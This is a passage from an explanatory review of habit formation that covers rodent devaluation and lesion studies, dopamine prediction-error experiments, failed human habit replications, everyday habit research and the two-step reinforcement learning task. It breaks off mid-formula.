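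Animals may fail a devaluation test for reasons other than habit. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained rats to press a lever on an interval schedule for 2, 8 or 16 days. Only the 8-day group clearly pressed less after eating its fill of the food it had worked for. The 16-day result looks like a habit, but the 2-day result probably isn't one, because the habit would have had to form within two days, disappear by day 8 and return by day 16. The rats trained for two days may not have learned enough about what the lever produced.

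In Manusky and colleagues' experiment, the devaluation procedure worked on the mice with less training, so a weak procedure is a poor explanation for its failure on the overtrained mice. Even so, the overtrained mice could have stopped using their knowledge of the outcome for some reason other than a stimulus-response link. The problem is at least as serious in human research, where *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to induce habits experimentally.

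### Damaging one system and sparing the other

Lesion experiments provide evidence that doesn't depend on training length alone. Most of them involve the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain that receives signals from the cortex and from dopamine neurons. In rodents, researchers distinguish its upper inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, from its upper outer part, the dorsolateral striatum.

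Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine (2004) trained rats on interval schedules long enough to make healthy rats insensitive to devaluation. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum also learned to press the lever, but they pressed less once the food was devalued. In 2005, the same researchers and Sean Ostlund damaged the rear of the dorsomedial striatum and used training that leaves healthy rats goal-directed. The damaged rats did not adjust when the food was devalued or when the link between action and outcome was broken.

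Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Dorsolateral damage made rats more responsive to the outcome, which is hard to explain as a general effect of injury. If only dorsomedial damage had changed the rats' behaviour, goal-directed control might just have been more demanding than habitual control, and so the first to fail after any injury.

Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau (2003) found a similar division in the rat's medial prefrontal cortex. They gave each rat long training on one response and short training on another. Healthy rats were sensitive to devaluation only for the less-trained response. Rats with prelimbic damage were insensitive for both responses, and rats with infralimbic damage were sensitive for both.

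Later work suggests that the infralimbic area influences the action as it happens. In *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018) recorded from infralimbic neurons in mice. The neurons carried information about the outcome during goal-directed actions but not during habits. When the researchers silenced the area just as habitual mice pressed the lever, the mice became sensitive again to a change in what pressing achieved. Manusky and colleagues got a similar result by inhibiting the dorsolateral striatum in overtrained mice. In both cases, the animals seem to have kept the ability to act on the outcome.

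The division of labor in the cortex is less well established than the one in the striatum. *Bad habits–good goals?* points out that researchers who study drug seeking and fear think the prelimbic area promotes a response and the infralimbic area suppresses it. On that view, an animal needs the infralimbic area to stop an unrewarded action, but Killcross and Coutureau's results imply that the area helps to keep such an action going. One proposed explanation is that each area contains several groups of neurons with different tasks, so destroying the whole area mixes their effects.

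The lesion results support two separable systems, but they can't show what the habit system stores. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum would remove habitual pressing whether that region held cached values or only stimulus-response links. Recordings of the signals that train these systems give more direct evidence.

### Dopamine and reward prediction errors

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons with the temporal-difference error. At first, the neurons fired briefly when a monkey received an unexpected drop of juice. After the monkey learned that a light or sound preceded the juice, the neurons fired at that cue instead of at the juice. If the juice didn't arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due.

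The temporal-difference error has the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1, the cue fully predicts it and discounting is negligible. The unexpected cue raises the prediction from 0 to 1, which gives an error of 1. When the juice comes, the error is 1 − 1 = 0, and when it doesn't, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. A signal for reward itself would still respond to the predicted juice and would not dip when the juice is omitted.

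*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced mice's water rewards with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres, using light to activate genetically modified cells. The results strengthened the case for reward prediction errors after several years of criticism. These errors can train cached values, but Miller and colleagues' habit rule requires an action prediction error instead.

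### A dopamine signal for repeated actions

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for that error in the tail, or rearmost part, of the striatum. A thirsty mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a burst of overlapping tones. If the tones were mostly low, it could get water from a port on one side, and if they were mostly high, from a port on the other.

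Destroying the tail of the striatum before training made the mice learn more slowly and reach lower accuracy. Removing only the dopamine neurons that connect to it had much the same effect, but the mice still moved between the ports as quickly as healthy ones.

The researchers measured dopamine with a protein that glows more brightly when dopamine binds to it. In the ventral (lower) striatum, dopamine rose sharply when a mouse received water. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse turned away from the side of the brain with the probe, and it hardly responded to water. Leaving out the sound did not significantly change the tail's response.

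To test whether the response to movement was an action prediction error, the researchers checked whether it depended on how predictable the movement was. If a mouse has turned left after a low sound so often that its habit strength is 0.95, turning left again should produce an error of only 0.05. Dopamine in the tail did decline as the mice learned the task. Their movements also changed with practice, but the number of trials accounted for more of the decline than speed or turning angle did. The response was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound.

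The researchers then replaced one familiar sound with white noise. The mice had no habit of turning in response to the noise, so the same turn should now produce a large error, and the dopamine response in the tail did increase. In the ventral striatum, the response to the noise was smaller than to the old sound, as we would expect if the mice had not yet learned that the noise predicted water. Novelty doesn't explain the increase in the tail, because the noise produced no significant response there when the researchers played it to mice wandering in an open arena.

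When the mice received more or less water than they expected, dopamine in the ventral striatum changed as a reward prediction error should, but dopamine in the tail of the striatum did not significantly respond. Dopamine there was also unaffected by changes in how much water the mice could expect from an action.

In the most informative test, the researchers used light to release extra dopamine in the tail on one side of the brain while the mice were at the central port, on trials where the sound favoured the opposite side. Over a session, the mice developed a bias towards the opposite side. They were no more likely to choose it on the stimulated trials themselves, so the dopamine hadn't simply made them turn. It seems to have strengthened the link between the sound and the turn.

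The timing and place of the stimulation mattered. Extra dopamine had no effect in the tail when the mice were finding out whether they had won water, or in the ventral striatum when they were choosing. In a separate task where mice chose freely between ports, stimulating the ventral striatum made them favour the stimulated port, but stimulating the tail didn't. Nor did the mice seek out or avoid places where they received stimulation in the tail. This suggests that they didn't experience the extra dopamine in the tail as a reward.

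Greenstreet and colleagues also simulated the task. An agent that learned only from action prediction errors never improved, because it started with random choices and learned to repeat them. An agent that learned only from reward prediction errors could master the task, and one that learned from both mastered it faster. In mice, switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training. The effects became consistent once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time and so had a useful pattern to repeat.

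In this simulation, the reward-trained system gradually loses its learned preferences for actions once rewards are no longer surprising. This leaves the repetition-trained system in control, with no need for Miller and colleagues' arbiter.

The experiment identifies a biological signal that repetition theories previously lacked, one that has the right properties and can influence later choices. Greenstreet and colleagues leave it to future work to establish what the signal contributes to habits. A link that forms without regard to value should survive devaluation, but the mice were thirsty, so they could have gone to the water out of habit or in pursuit of a goal.

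It is also unclear how far the result applies outside the tail. Lesion studies of habit mostly concern the dorsolateral striatum, and Greenstreet and colleagues found responses to reward in its rear part, just in front of the tail. In *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) recorded similar dopamine activity in the ventral, dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum, all of it related to the value of cues and to feedback about rewards. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that movement-related dopamine elsewhere may also carry action prediction errors, but demonstrated this only in the tail.

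Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum also responds to threats such as loud noises and puffs of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw these dopamine responses in the same mice. They suggest that different dopamine neurons may carry the two signals. The study's findings also fit compression and Bayesian theories, because the same kind of error can train a default policy or a prior over actions. They are mainly evidence against the idea that every learned response depends on a stored value.

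### Errors about neutral cues and direction

A dopamine signal that doesn't depend on reward isn't necessarily related to habit. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) played rats pairs of cues that meant nothing to them, with A always followed by B and C always followed by D. Later the rats learned that food followed B but not D. When the researchers then played A and C alone, the rats checked the food port more during A, though food had never followed it. They had evidently combined their knowledge that A leads to B and that B leads to food.

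The researchers measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, and in the dorsomedial striatum. During the first stage, before any cue was linked to food, all four cues at first produced similar responses. These declined with repetition, but faster for B and D, which the rats could predict from the preceding cue. In another group of five rats, the researchers reversed the order so that B came before A and D before C. They measured dopamine only in the nucleus accumbens in this group. The responses to B and D returned at once, which would not have happened if the rats had merely grown used to these cues.

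An agent that learns only about reward would have no errors at this stage, because it would expect no reward and receive none. An agent that learns which state follows which would have errors like these. Such errors could train the one-step model that a planner uses, or a successor representation, and would help explain why dopamine is involved in model-based choices, as Russek and colleagues discuss. In this experiment, a value-free error accompanies learning that later supports flexible behaviour, whereas in Greenstreet and colleagues' experiment it strengthens a response.

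Brown, Zi and colleagues (2026), in *Striatum-wide dopamine encodes trajectory errors separated from value*, found that dopamine in the striatum also depends on the direction of travel: when mice saw a visual cue, it rose if they were heading towards their goal and fell if they were heading away. The change was larger when they moved faster. This "trajectory error" occurred alongside the usual response to the cue's value, but the two differed in timing and in where they were strongest.

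Brown and colleagues nevertheless reproduced both signals with a standard reward-learning algorithm, using an ordinary reward prediction error and a mixture of sensory and movement information. This makes sense because a mouse that turns towards its goal becomes more likely to get a reward. A link with movement therefore isn't enough to show that a dopamine signal is value-free, which is why Greenstreet and colleagues' tests with different amounts of water are important. It isn't yet known whether mice use the trajectory signal to learn, to correct their course or both. According to Technology Networks' *Dopamine Encodes Direction Errors To Steer Behavior*, the team is now manipulating the signals to find out.

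### Catching the moment of the switch

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull asked whether behaviour becomes habitual gradually or all at once. Devaluation experiments are poorly suited to answering this because they usually test groups of animals at one or two points in training. If each animal switched in a single trial, but at a different time from the others, the group average would still change smoothly.

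Moore, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing abrupt transitions from goal-directed to habitual behavior*, found a way to follow individual mice continuously. *Nature Communications* published the work, first released as a preprint, in March 2026. Experimenters usually keep mice thirsty so that they will work for water, but a very thirsty mouse responds almost every time, whether from habit or because it wants the water. Moore and colleagues instead let mice drink as much slightly sour water as they liked in their home cages. During training, the mice could lick after one tone for a drop of plain water, which tasted better, and had to avoid licking after another.

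These mice learned to tell the tones apart about as fast as thirsty mice did. But they responded to the rewarded tone in bouts, as though they wanted plain water only some of the time. In the preprint, 10 of the 12 mice did this, and 8 of those 10 later began responding almost every time. On average, this change came after about 3,800 trials, more than 2,000 trials after the mice had mastered the task. Neither their weight nor their drinking at home indicated that they had become thirstier.

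The researchers fitted a statistical model in which a mouse moves between hidden states to find more precisely when the change happened. The best version had an engaged state, in which the mouse licked after 98% of rewarded tones, and a disengaged state, in which it licked after 35%. Before the change, the mice spent about half their time in each state, and afterwards they were nearly always engaged. The final move into the engaged state took fewer than five trials.

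Several other changes after the switch suggest that the mice responded every time out of habit rather than because they had become more attentive. They licked in a more uniform pattern and started sooner. In the three sour-water mice whose eyes the researchers recorded, the pupils also widened less after mistakes. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum made the switch rarer. Among the mice that fluctuated, about 20% of those with the damage went on to switch, compared with 60% of those that had sham surgery.

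The devaluation evidence in the preprint is less direct. The researchers couldn't fill the sour-water mice with plain water, because these mice drank it only now and then. They instead tested five thirsty mice before and after session 13, when the sour-water mice typically switched. Free water beforehand almost abolished licking in the early test and reduced it by less in the later one. *Revealing abrupt transitions from goal-directed to habitual behavior* (Wang, 2025), a conference abstract from the same team, adds that mice became insensitive to devaluation of a specific taste, and that signals about the outcome dropped suddenly in the dorsolateral striatum on the trial of the switch and in the dorsomedial striatum a few trials later.

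The switch may have been less sudden than "fewer than five trials" implies. A model with two hidden states tends to describe any change as a jump between them. Most mice also switched at the very start of a session, so the cause could have developed in the hours since the previous session. Moore and colleagues suspect that processing between sessions plays a part.

### Sudden behaviour and gradual learning

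A gradual process can produce a sudden change. In Daw and colleagues' model, the uncertainties of the planner and the cache change slowly, but control passes to the cache on the trial when its uncertainty falls below the planner's. Keramati and colleagues' agent likewise stops planning once the expected benefit of planning drops below the reward lost by taking the time to plan.

Abrupt switching is harder to reconcile with theories in which habit and goal blend smoothly. Under Miller and colleagues' rule, habit strength tracks how often the animal responds. A mouse that spends half its time in each of Moore and colleagues' two states licks after about two-thirds of rewarded tones. With a low learning rate, its habit strength would settle near two-thirds, so it would not keep building towards a switch thousands of trials later. With a higher learning rate, its habit strength would rise and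 fall with each bout of licking.

Feedback might solve this problem. During an unusually long engaged spell, the habit would grow stronger and make the mouse more likely to lick, which would strengthen the habit further. Beyond some point, the habit could sustain itself even when the mouse had little interest in the water. Moore and colleagues instead favour a higher-level process that determines which system is in control. Some of the mice later returned to goal-directed behaviour, according to Johns Hopkins University's *Habits form far faster than science previously thought, new research shows*. This is consistent with a higher-level process that can switch control in both directions, but a self-sustaining habit could also break down after a long enough interruption.

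The cause of the switch to habit need not determine how much an animal then performs the habit. Nozomi Asaoka, Diane Pagano and Yasunori Hayashi separated the two in a study published in July 2026. According to Kyoto University's *Unraveling the mysteries of habit formation* (2026), they first trained mice to act in a goal-directed way, then gave them four days of training designed to produce a habit, which let them compare the same animal's brain before and after the change.

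Connections from the anterior cingulate cortex to the retrosplenial cortex, two areas near the midline of the brain, weakened as the mice became habitual. A second pathway, from the lateral orbitofrontal cortex to the central striatum, was related to how much they performed the habit. Mice with strong responses in this pathway stayed as active as before, while mice with weaker responses did less, even though both had formed the habit. Neuroscience News' *Dual Brain Circuits Drive Habit Formation* adds that when the researchers erased the changes in one pathway, either the mice's strategy or their level of activity changed, but not both. All the mice were male.

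Theories that use a single number for habit strength have difficulty explaining this result, because that number determines both whether habit controls an action and how likely the action is. Bogacz's model accommodates it more easily because it stores a habitual rate of pressing separately from the habit system's certainty about that rate, so a mouse can have a firm habit of pressing slowly. For the same reason, the number of presses in a devaluation test is a poor measure of how habitual an animal has become unless researchers compare it with that animal's own rate when the outcome is still valuable.

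## Human habits in the laboratory and in daily life

Long training can make a rat keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. In 2009, researchers produced the same change in people with a task much like the rat's, but later attempts to repeat the result failed. Some researchers think the volunteers in those attempts formed habits so quickly that extra training had no further effect. Others think the volunteers were pursuing a goal all along.

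### One day of training or three

Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported the successful experiment in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (2009). Participants looked at abstract images while lying in a brain scanner. One image signaled that pressing a certain button could earn M&Ms, and another that a different button could earn corn chips. People could press as often as they liked, and a reward became available every ten seconds on average. This is called an interval schedule, and it tends to produce habits in rats.

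Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and used the buttons again in a test without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while the three-day group kept pressing. During training, activity increased in the rear of the putamen, which roughly corresponds to the rodent dorsolateral striatum.

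*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments that Sanne de Wit and colleagues ran on the same question between 2011 and 2016. The last two were replications of the snack task.

| Task | People | Less practice | More practice | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue | Researchers disconnected the shock to one wrist |
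| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue | Researchers removed one earpiece |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue | Instructions said that some coins now cost points |
| Press a button for snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | Participants ate their fill |
| Press a button for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | Participants ate their fill |

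More practice did not reliably make people less flexible in any of the five experiments. In the shock experiment, for example, participants responded 74 percentage points less often to the cue for the disconnected wrist and only 2 points less often to the other cue. The noise experiment came closest to an effect, but people with 96 trials per cue were if anything more flexible than people with 48, whereas a growing habit would have made them less flexible.

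The snack replications differed from the original study in two ways that might matter. Participants sat outside the scanner, which is noisy and possibly stressful. They were also told at the start of every training day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want any more food, whereas Tricomi's participants were told this only on the first day. In the original study, the one-day group therefore took the test on the same day as they heard this instruction and the three-day group took it two days later, which could have produced some of the difference between the groups.

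Eva Pool and colleagues (2022) then ran the snack task at several laboratories, and Rani Gera and colleagues (2023) ran it inside a scanner. Neither team found that three days of training made people less sensitive to devaluation than one day did. Because the effect did not appear even in the scanner, the absence of scanner noise and stress is a less likely reason for the earlier failures.

### Fast habits or weak devaluation

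Both teams also looked at individuals, using an index of how far each person adjusted:

$$\text{adjustment}=(\text{valued}_{\text{after}}-\text{valued}_{\text{before}})-(\text{devalued}_{\text{after}}-\text{devalued}_{\text{before}})$$

Each term is a rate in presses per second. Suppose someone used to press three times a second for both snacks and now presses three times a second for one and once a second for the other. Their score is (3 − 3) − (1 − 3) = 2. Someone who still presses three times a second for both scores 0.

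When the researchers sorted people into clusters by this index, most in both training groups fell into a cluster near zero. The overall sensitivity to devaluation came from a minority who adjusted strongly. Pool's and Gera's teams concluded that a single day of training had given most participants a habit, so two more days could make little difference.

*Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, a brain-imaging study of 199 people, gives this view some support. It reports that activity patterns in the left posterior putamen during initial learning predicted who would later ignore devaluation, in both healthy adults and psychiatric patients. These people therefore already differed from the others before the devaluation. They could have had a stronger tendency to form habits, but they might instead have wanted the reward more during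 training and kept wanting it after it was devalued.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the apparent habits were ordinary attempts to get food. Participants knew they didn't have to eat what they earned during the test, so someone who was full could sensibly collect snacks for later. Some might have stopped eating early because they didn't want to look greedy, and others might have pressed out of boredom. The original teams had checked that people rated the eaten snack as less pleasant on average, but the average can fall even if many people like the snack as much as before.

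They also find it implausible that a habit could reach full strength in a day. If repetition strengthens habits, three days of it should produce a stronger habit than one day, and a good test should detect the difference.

Their own experiment replaced the snacks with money. Participants pressed keys to earn pictures of gold bars and diamonds, which added equally to a payment of up to €15. One group completed two blocks of training in one day, and the other completed 12 blocks over three days. A message then announced a crisis in which one of the two items would reduce the payment. People might still collect a snack they don't currently want so they can eat it later, but they have no such reason to collect an item that loses them money. The researchers analyzed data from 107 people after excluding 16 who had not learned which image went with which item.

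The amount of training again had no significant effect on how much people adjusted. But this time 71 of the 107 people fell into the more sensitive cluster, including 40 of the 52 with three days of training and 31 of the 55 with one day, the opposite of the pattern overtraining should produce. Even the less sensitive cluster adjusted about as much, on average, as the sensitive clusters in the snack studies.

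The team had predicted a single goal-directed cluster but found a second one. Participants in the second cluster rated the costly item as less unpleasant than the others did, which suggests that some of them had missed or misunderstood the message. The index also misclassified a few participants as insensitive even though they never pressed for the costly item during the test, because they had pressed so little during training that their scores could hardly change.

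Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the snack data and found that people whose liking for the eaten snack fell more, relative to the other snack, tended to adjust their pressing more. The correlation was 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. In the money experiment, the correlation between ratings and adjustment was 0.32. Changes in hunger did not predict adjustment in either snack study.

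These correlations are fairly weak, so poor devaluation may explain only some of the persistent pressing, though a single pleasantness rating is a crude measure. The change from a mostly insensitive sample to a mostly sensitive one is better evidence for this explanation, but the researchers changed both the reward and the way it lost its value, and had no comparison group that ate snacks. I would be surprised if most people in the snack studies had strong habits after one day, but the money experiment doesn't show whether three days of training builds a weaker habit that people can override.

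Eder and colleagues looked for signs of such overriding in the brain. Their 41 volunteers learned which shapes went with which fictitious currencies and, separately, which buttons earned each currency. Seeing a shape then made people press more for its currency, but this effect disappeared once the researchers declared that currency worthless. The team had expected more activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region associated with cognitive control, as people held the response back, but activity there fell. The shape may have stopped prompting the response when its currency lost its value, leaving people with nothing to hold back. Participants had never practised pressing the buttons while looking at the shapes, so the result may not apply to responses repeated thousands of times.

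### Reversing the link between pressing and reward

Contingency degradation tests for habits without making a reward less valuable. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that used this test, with 50, 57 and 147 people.

During training, each second with a key press had a 60% chance of a reward, and each second without one earned nothing. Participants practised with one shape on the screen for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for six. In the test, each second without a press had a 90% chance of a reward, while pressing still had a 60% chance, so the best strategy was to stop pressing.

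People mostly pressed less, by about the same amount for both shapes. In the largest experiment, they pressed in 91% of seconds during training, compared with 40% in the test for the heavily practised shape and 38% for the other. In the first experiment, the researchers saw a hint of an overtraining effect when they looked only at each person's first test. They designed the larger experiment to check this and found no such effect.

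The people who kept pressing tended to be those who still believed that pressing helped. Their persistence therefore seems to come more from a mistaken belief than from habit, much as persistence in the snack task may come from a continuing appetite. Overtrained mice did persist under a similar reversal, so either the human training was too short or people are better than mice at stopping themselves.

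### Too little time to override a habit

Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested the second possibility in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (2019). Participants learned which key to press for each of four symbols, in a single session or over four days. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols, and participants learned the new arrangement.

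In the forced-response test that followed, participants had to press a key in time with the last of four evenly spaced tones. The researchers showed the symbol earlier or later in the series to control how long each person had to prepare. They counted pressing the previously correct key as a habitual error. With 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, people made more of these errors after four days of practice than after one session. With more time, the difference disappeared.

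This is good evidence that practice had strengthened a response that people could normally suppress. It also explains how someone could have a habit and still pass an unhurried devaluation test. But Hardwick's team changed which response was correct, not the value of the outcome. David Luque and colleagues came closer to the standard test by combining devaluation with a deadline of about half a second. After three days of training, people were slower to adjust to a devalued outcome if they had practised the original response more. This effect disappeared when they had four seconds to respond.

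Time pressure does not always reveal an effect of practice. The coin task in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* gave people only a second to respond, and extra training made no difference. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022) gave people 600 milliseconds to decide whether to collect an ice cream from a passing vehicle. When an ice cream stopped being worth points, people collected it by mistake more often than one that had not been valuable during training. Seeing some vehicles three times as often made the responses feel more automatic but did not increase these mistakes.

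The kind of response may matter. According to Yue Du and Adrian Haith, people form habits more readily when choosing which response to make than when deciding whether to respond. Hardwick's participants had to replace one key press with another, whereas people in the snack, reversal and ice-cream tasks mainly had to hold back a press, which may be easier to control.

Mental load may matter too. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a maze task in which overtraining increased slips, even after the researchers removed the earlier steps of each trial. When they tested people in only one context, so nobody had to keep recalling which plan applied, the effect was only a trend.

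### Measuring repetition

People who make habitual errors after practice may have learned from repetition, reward or both. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the contribution of repetition directly. Sixty people watched for targets in four locations and had 600 milliseconds to press the matching key. Over two days they completed 14 blocks of 480 trials. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of 12 locations, but the researchers did not tell participants about it.

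On 15% of trials, two targets appeared and the participant could choose either. One had an 80% chance of earning a point and the other a 20% chance, and participants knew which locations were better. In the repeating blocks, one target was always the next in the sequence. Habit and goal favoured the same key when this was the better target, and different keys when it was the worse one.

People chose the better target about 85% of the time overall. They chose it more often when it came next in the sequence, less often when the other target came next, and at an intermediate rate in random blocks. The sequence also made people about 10 milliseconds faster on single-target trials, and those who sped up the most tended to be the most influenced by it when they had a choice.

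To model these choices, the researchers gave each key $a$ a repetition score based on the participant's last two presses:

$$R(a)=\frac{\text{times } a \text{ has followed those two presses}}{\text{times any key has followed those two presses}}$$

Suppose someone has pressed the second key and then the fourth 40 times, and pressed the first key next on 30 of those occasions. When they press the second key and then the fourth again, the first key's score is 30/40 = 0.75. Like Miller and colleagues' habit rule, this score ignores reward, but it counts all past actions equally, while their rule gives recent actions more weight.

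The simplest model combines the score with learned values:

$$P(\text{better target})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_Q\,\Delta Q+\theta_R\,\Delta R)}}$$

$\Delta Q$ and $\Delta R$ are the better target's advantages in value and repetition score, and $\theta_Q$ and $\theta_R$ set how strongly each advantage affects the choice. If $\theta_Q$ is 3, $\theta_R$ is 1 and $\Delta Q$ is 0.6, a person with no habit favoring either target chooses the better one 86% of the time. A repetition advantage of 0.75 raises this to 93%, and a disadvantage of the same size lowers it to 74%.

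Wagner and colleagues compared three models that used the repetition score with three that used only learned values, with weights that differed by trial type. They scored the models on predictive accuracy, adjusted for each model's flexibility, with lower scores being better. The repetition models averaged 43,330 and the others 44,306, so a habit that changes with repetition described the choices better than an influence of fixed strength.

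The best model, with a score of 43,196, also allowed the habit's influence to change when the habit conflicted with a person's goal. The simplest repetition model scored 43,443, which is close given the uncertainty of about 290 in each score. At the individual level, the researchers found substantial evidence for the more flexible model in 30 people and for the simpler one in seven.

The researchers also modelled each choice as a build-up of noisy evidence towards one of two responses. When the sequence favoured the better target, people started closer to choosing it. When the sequence favoured the worse target, evidence for the better one built up more slowly. People may therefore prepare a helpful habit in advance but deal with an unhelpful one only after they see the targets.

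Wagner and colleagues conclude that people learned the habit through repetition alone, but their model comparison does not support a claim that strong. For instance, none of the competing models stored a value for a whole sequence of presses. Participants may also have learned where the next target would appear rather than which key to press next, since the two matched on all single-target trials.

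### Habits outside the laboratory

A few days of key presses in the laboratory may not produce the kind of habit that people form over years of making coffee or driving to work. In *Habits in everyday life* (2002), Wendy Wood, Jeffrey Quinn and Deborah Kashy asked people to record once an hour what they were doing. They counted an action as habitual if the person did it almost every day and usually in the same setting. In studies of this kind, an estimated third to a half of behaviour meets that definition.

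Those figures measure how much of life is repetitive. A person who takes the same train every morning because it is still the fastest would count as acting from habit, even if they would switch as soon as a faster one appeared.

To study how new habits form, Phillippa Lally and colleagues (2010) asked 96 volunteers to choose something to eat, drink or do every day in the same situation, such as after breakfast, and to rate how automatic it felt. For many people, the ratings rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The median time to reach 95% of the final level was 66 days, ranging from 18 to 254.

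The often-repeated figure of 66 days comes from 39 people whose ratings fitted this curve well. The study lasted 84 days, so the longest times are projections. Ratings are also an uncertain guide to behaviour. In both the Amsterdam snack experiment and the ice-cream task, practice made responses feel somewhat more automatic without making people less flexible. But in a second ice-cream experiment with longer training, Watson and colleagues found that people who gave higher ratings made more slips.

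Ratings can still help identify the conditions in which automaticity develops. *Habits, Quick and Easy* reports that people rated exercise, hand washing and taking medication as more automatic if they did them often, in a stable context and with some reward. For smoking, frequency and context predicted the ratings but reward did not. These are correlations, so they cannot show whether reward strengthens a habit directly or just leads people to repeat the behaviour.

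In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023), Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues used electronic records instead of ratings. The records covered more than 30,000 gym members and more than 3,000 hospital workers, with over 12 million observations of gym attendance and 40 million of hand washing. For each person, the researchers trained a model to predict the behaviour from circumstances such as the day of the week and the time since the last visit. They treated a habit as formed when the predictions stopped improving. Gym habits typically took months to form, and hand-washing habits took weeks.

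Predictability can be measured without asking people to judge how automatic their own behaviour is, but a deliberate routine can be just as predictable as a habit. Someone may go to the gym every Tuesday because their favourite class is on Tuesdays. The researchers found that more predictable members responded less to a programme encouraging extra visits. We would expect this if the visits were habitual, but these members may also have already been going as often as they wanted.

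*Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* describes two field studies of toothbrushing. A model that calculated habit strength predicted the next day's brushing better than questionnaires did. But simple summaries of past brushing, which used no theory of habit, predicted it equally well, so the model's success is weak evidence about the mechanism behind the behavior.

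A test in daily life is more informative if it also changes the outcome. David Neal and colleagues did this by giving people stale popcorn. Those with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more than other people did in a cinema, but not in a meeting room. A greater liking for popcorn would not explain why the difference depended on the room. The experiment supports the idea that a familiar setting can trigger an established habit, though it cannot show how much repetition was needed to form the habit.

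In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) controlled both the training and the outcome by putting the task on people's own phones. Participants could open a game whenever they liked, at a small cost per visit, to search for gold worth real money. Their virtual warehouse filled up on the third day for one group and the tenth day for two others, so further gold was worthless until the next day.

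In the researchers' statistical model, visits after the warehouse filled were about 88% lower than in the previous day's comparison for the short-training group, and about 77% and 72% lower for the two groups with longer training. More practice therefore made people less sensitive to devaluation in this model. However, an index of each person's adjustment did not confirm this, averaging 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training. More time in a natural setting may help researchers produce habits, but this experiment did not provide a reliable way to tell which individuals had formed one.

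## Human choice experiments that fit learning models

A devaluation test gives researchers one brief chance to see whether a person is acting from habit. In other experiments, people make hundreds of choices while the rewards keep changing slightly. Researchers fit reinforcement learning models to those choices to estimate how much each person plans and how much they rely on stored values. The two-step task is the best-known and most criticized of these experiments.

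### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the task with 17 adults in a brain scanner. On each of 201 trials, the participant first chose between two Tibetan characters, A and B. Choosing A led to one coloured screen (say pink) 70% of the time and to another (say blue) 30% of the time. Choosing B reversed these percentages. Each screen offered two more characters to choose from, each with its own chance of paying out money. The four chances drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants had to keep learning. They knew that each first choice led mainly to one screen, but they had to find out which.

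The rare transitions separate the two kinds of learner. Suppose a participant values all four second-stage characters at 0.5, chooses A, lands on the blue screen and wins. With a learning rate of 0.4, the value of the winning character rises to 0.7. A model-based learner works out how likely each first choice is to lead back to it:

$$Q_{MB}(A)=0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.7=0.56\qquad Q_{MB}(B)=0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.7=0.64$$

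It therefore switches to B, even though it just won after choosing A. The simplest model-free learner credits the win to its first choice, regardless of what happened in between. Its value for A rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while its value for B stays at 0.5, so it chooses A again.

| Last trial | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
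| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

If people were purely model-free, only the reward would affect whether they repeated their first choice. If they were purely model-based, the effect of the reward would depend on the transition. Daw and colleagues found both patterns in the group. Of the 17 participants, 14 showed a clear effect of reward, 10 showed a clear effect of the combination of reward and transition, and 7 showed both.

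### Fitting a mixture

These patterns use only the previous trial. A fitted model uses the whole history of choices and rewards. Daw and colleagues gave each first choice a weighted average of its two values,

$$Q(a)=w\,Q_{MB}(a)+(1-w)\,Q_{MF}(a)$$

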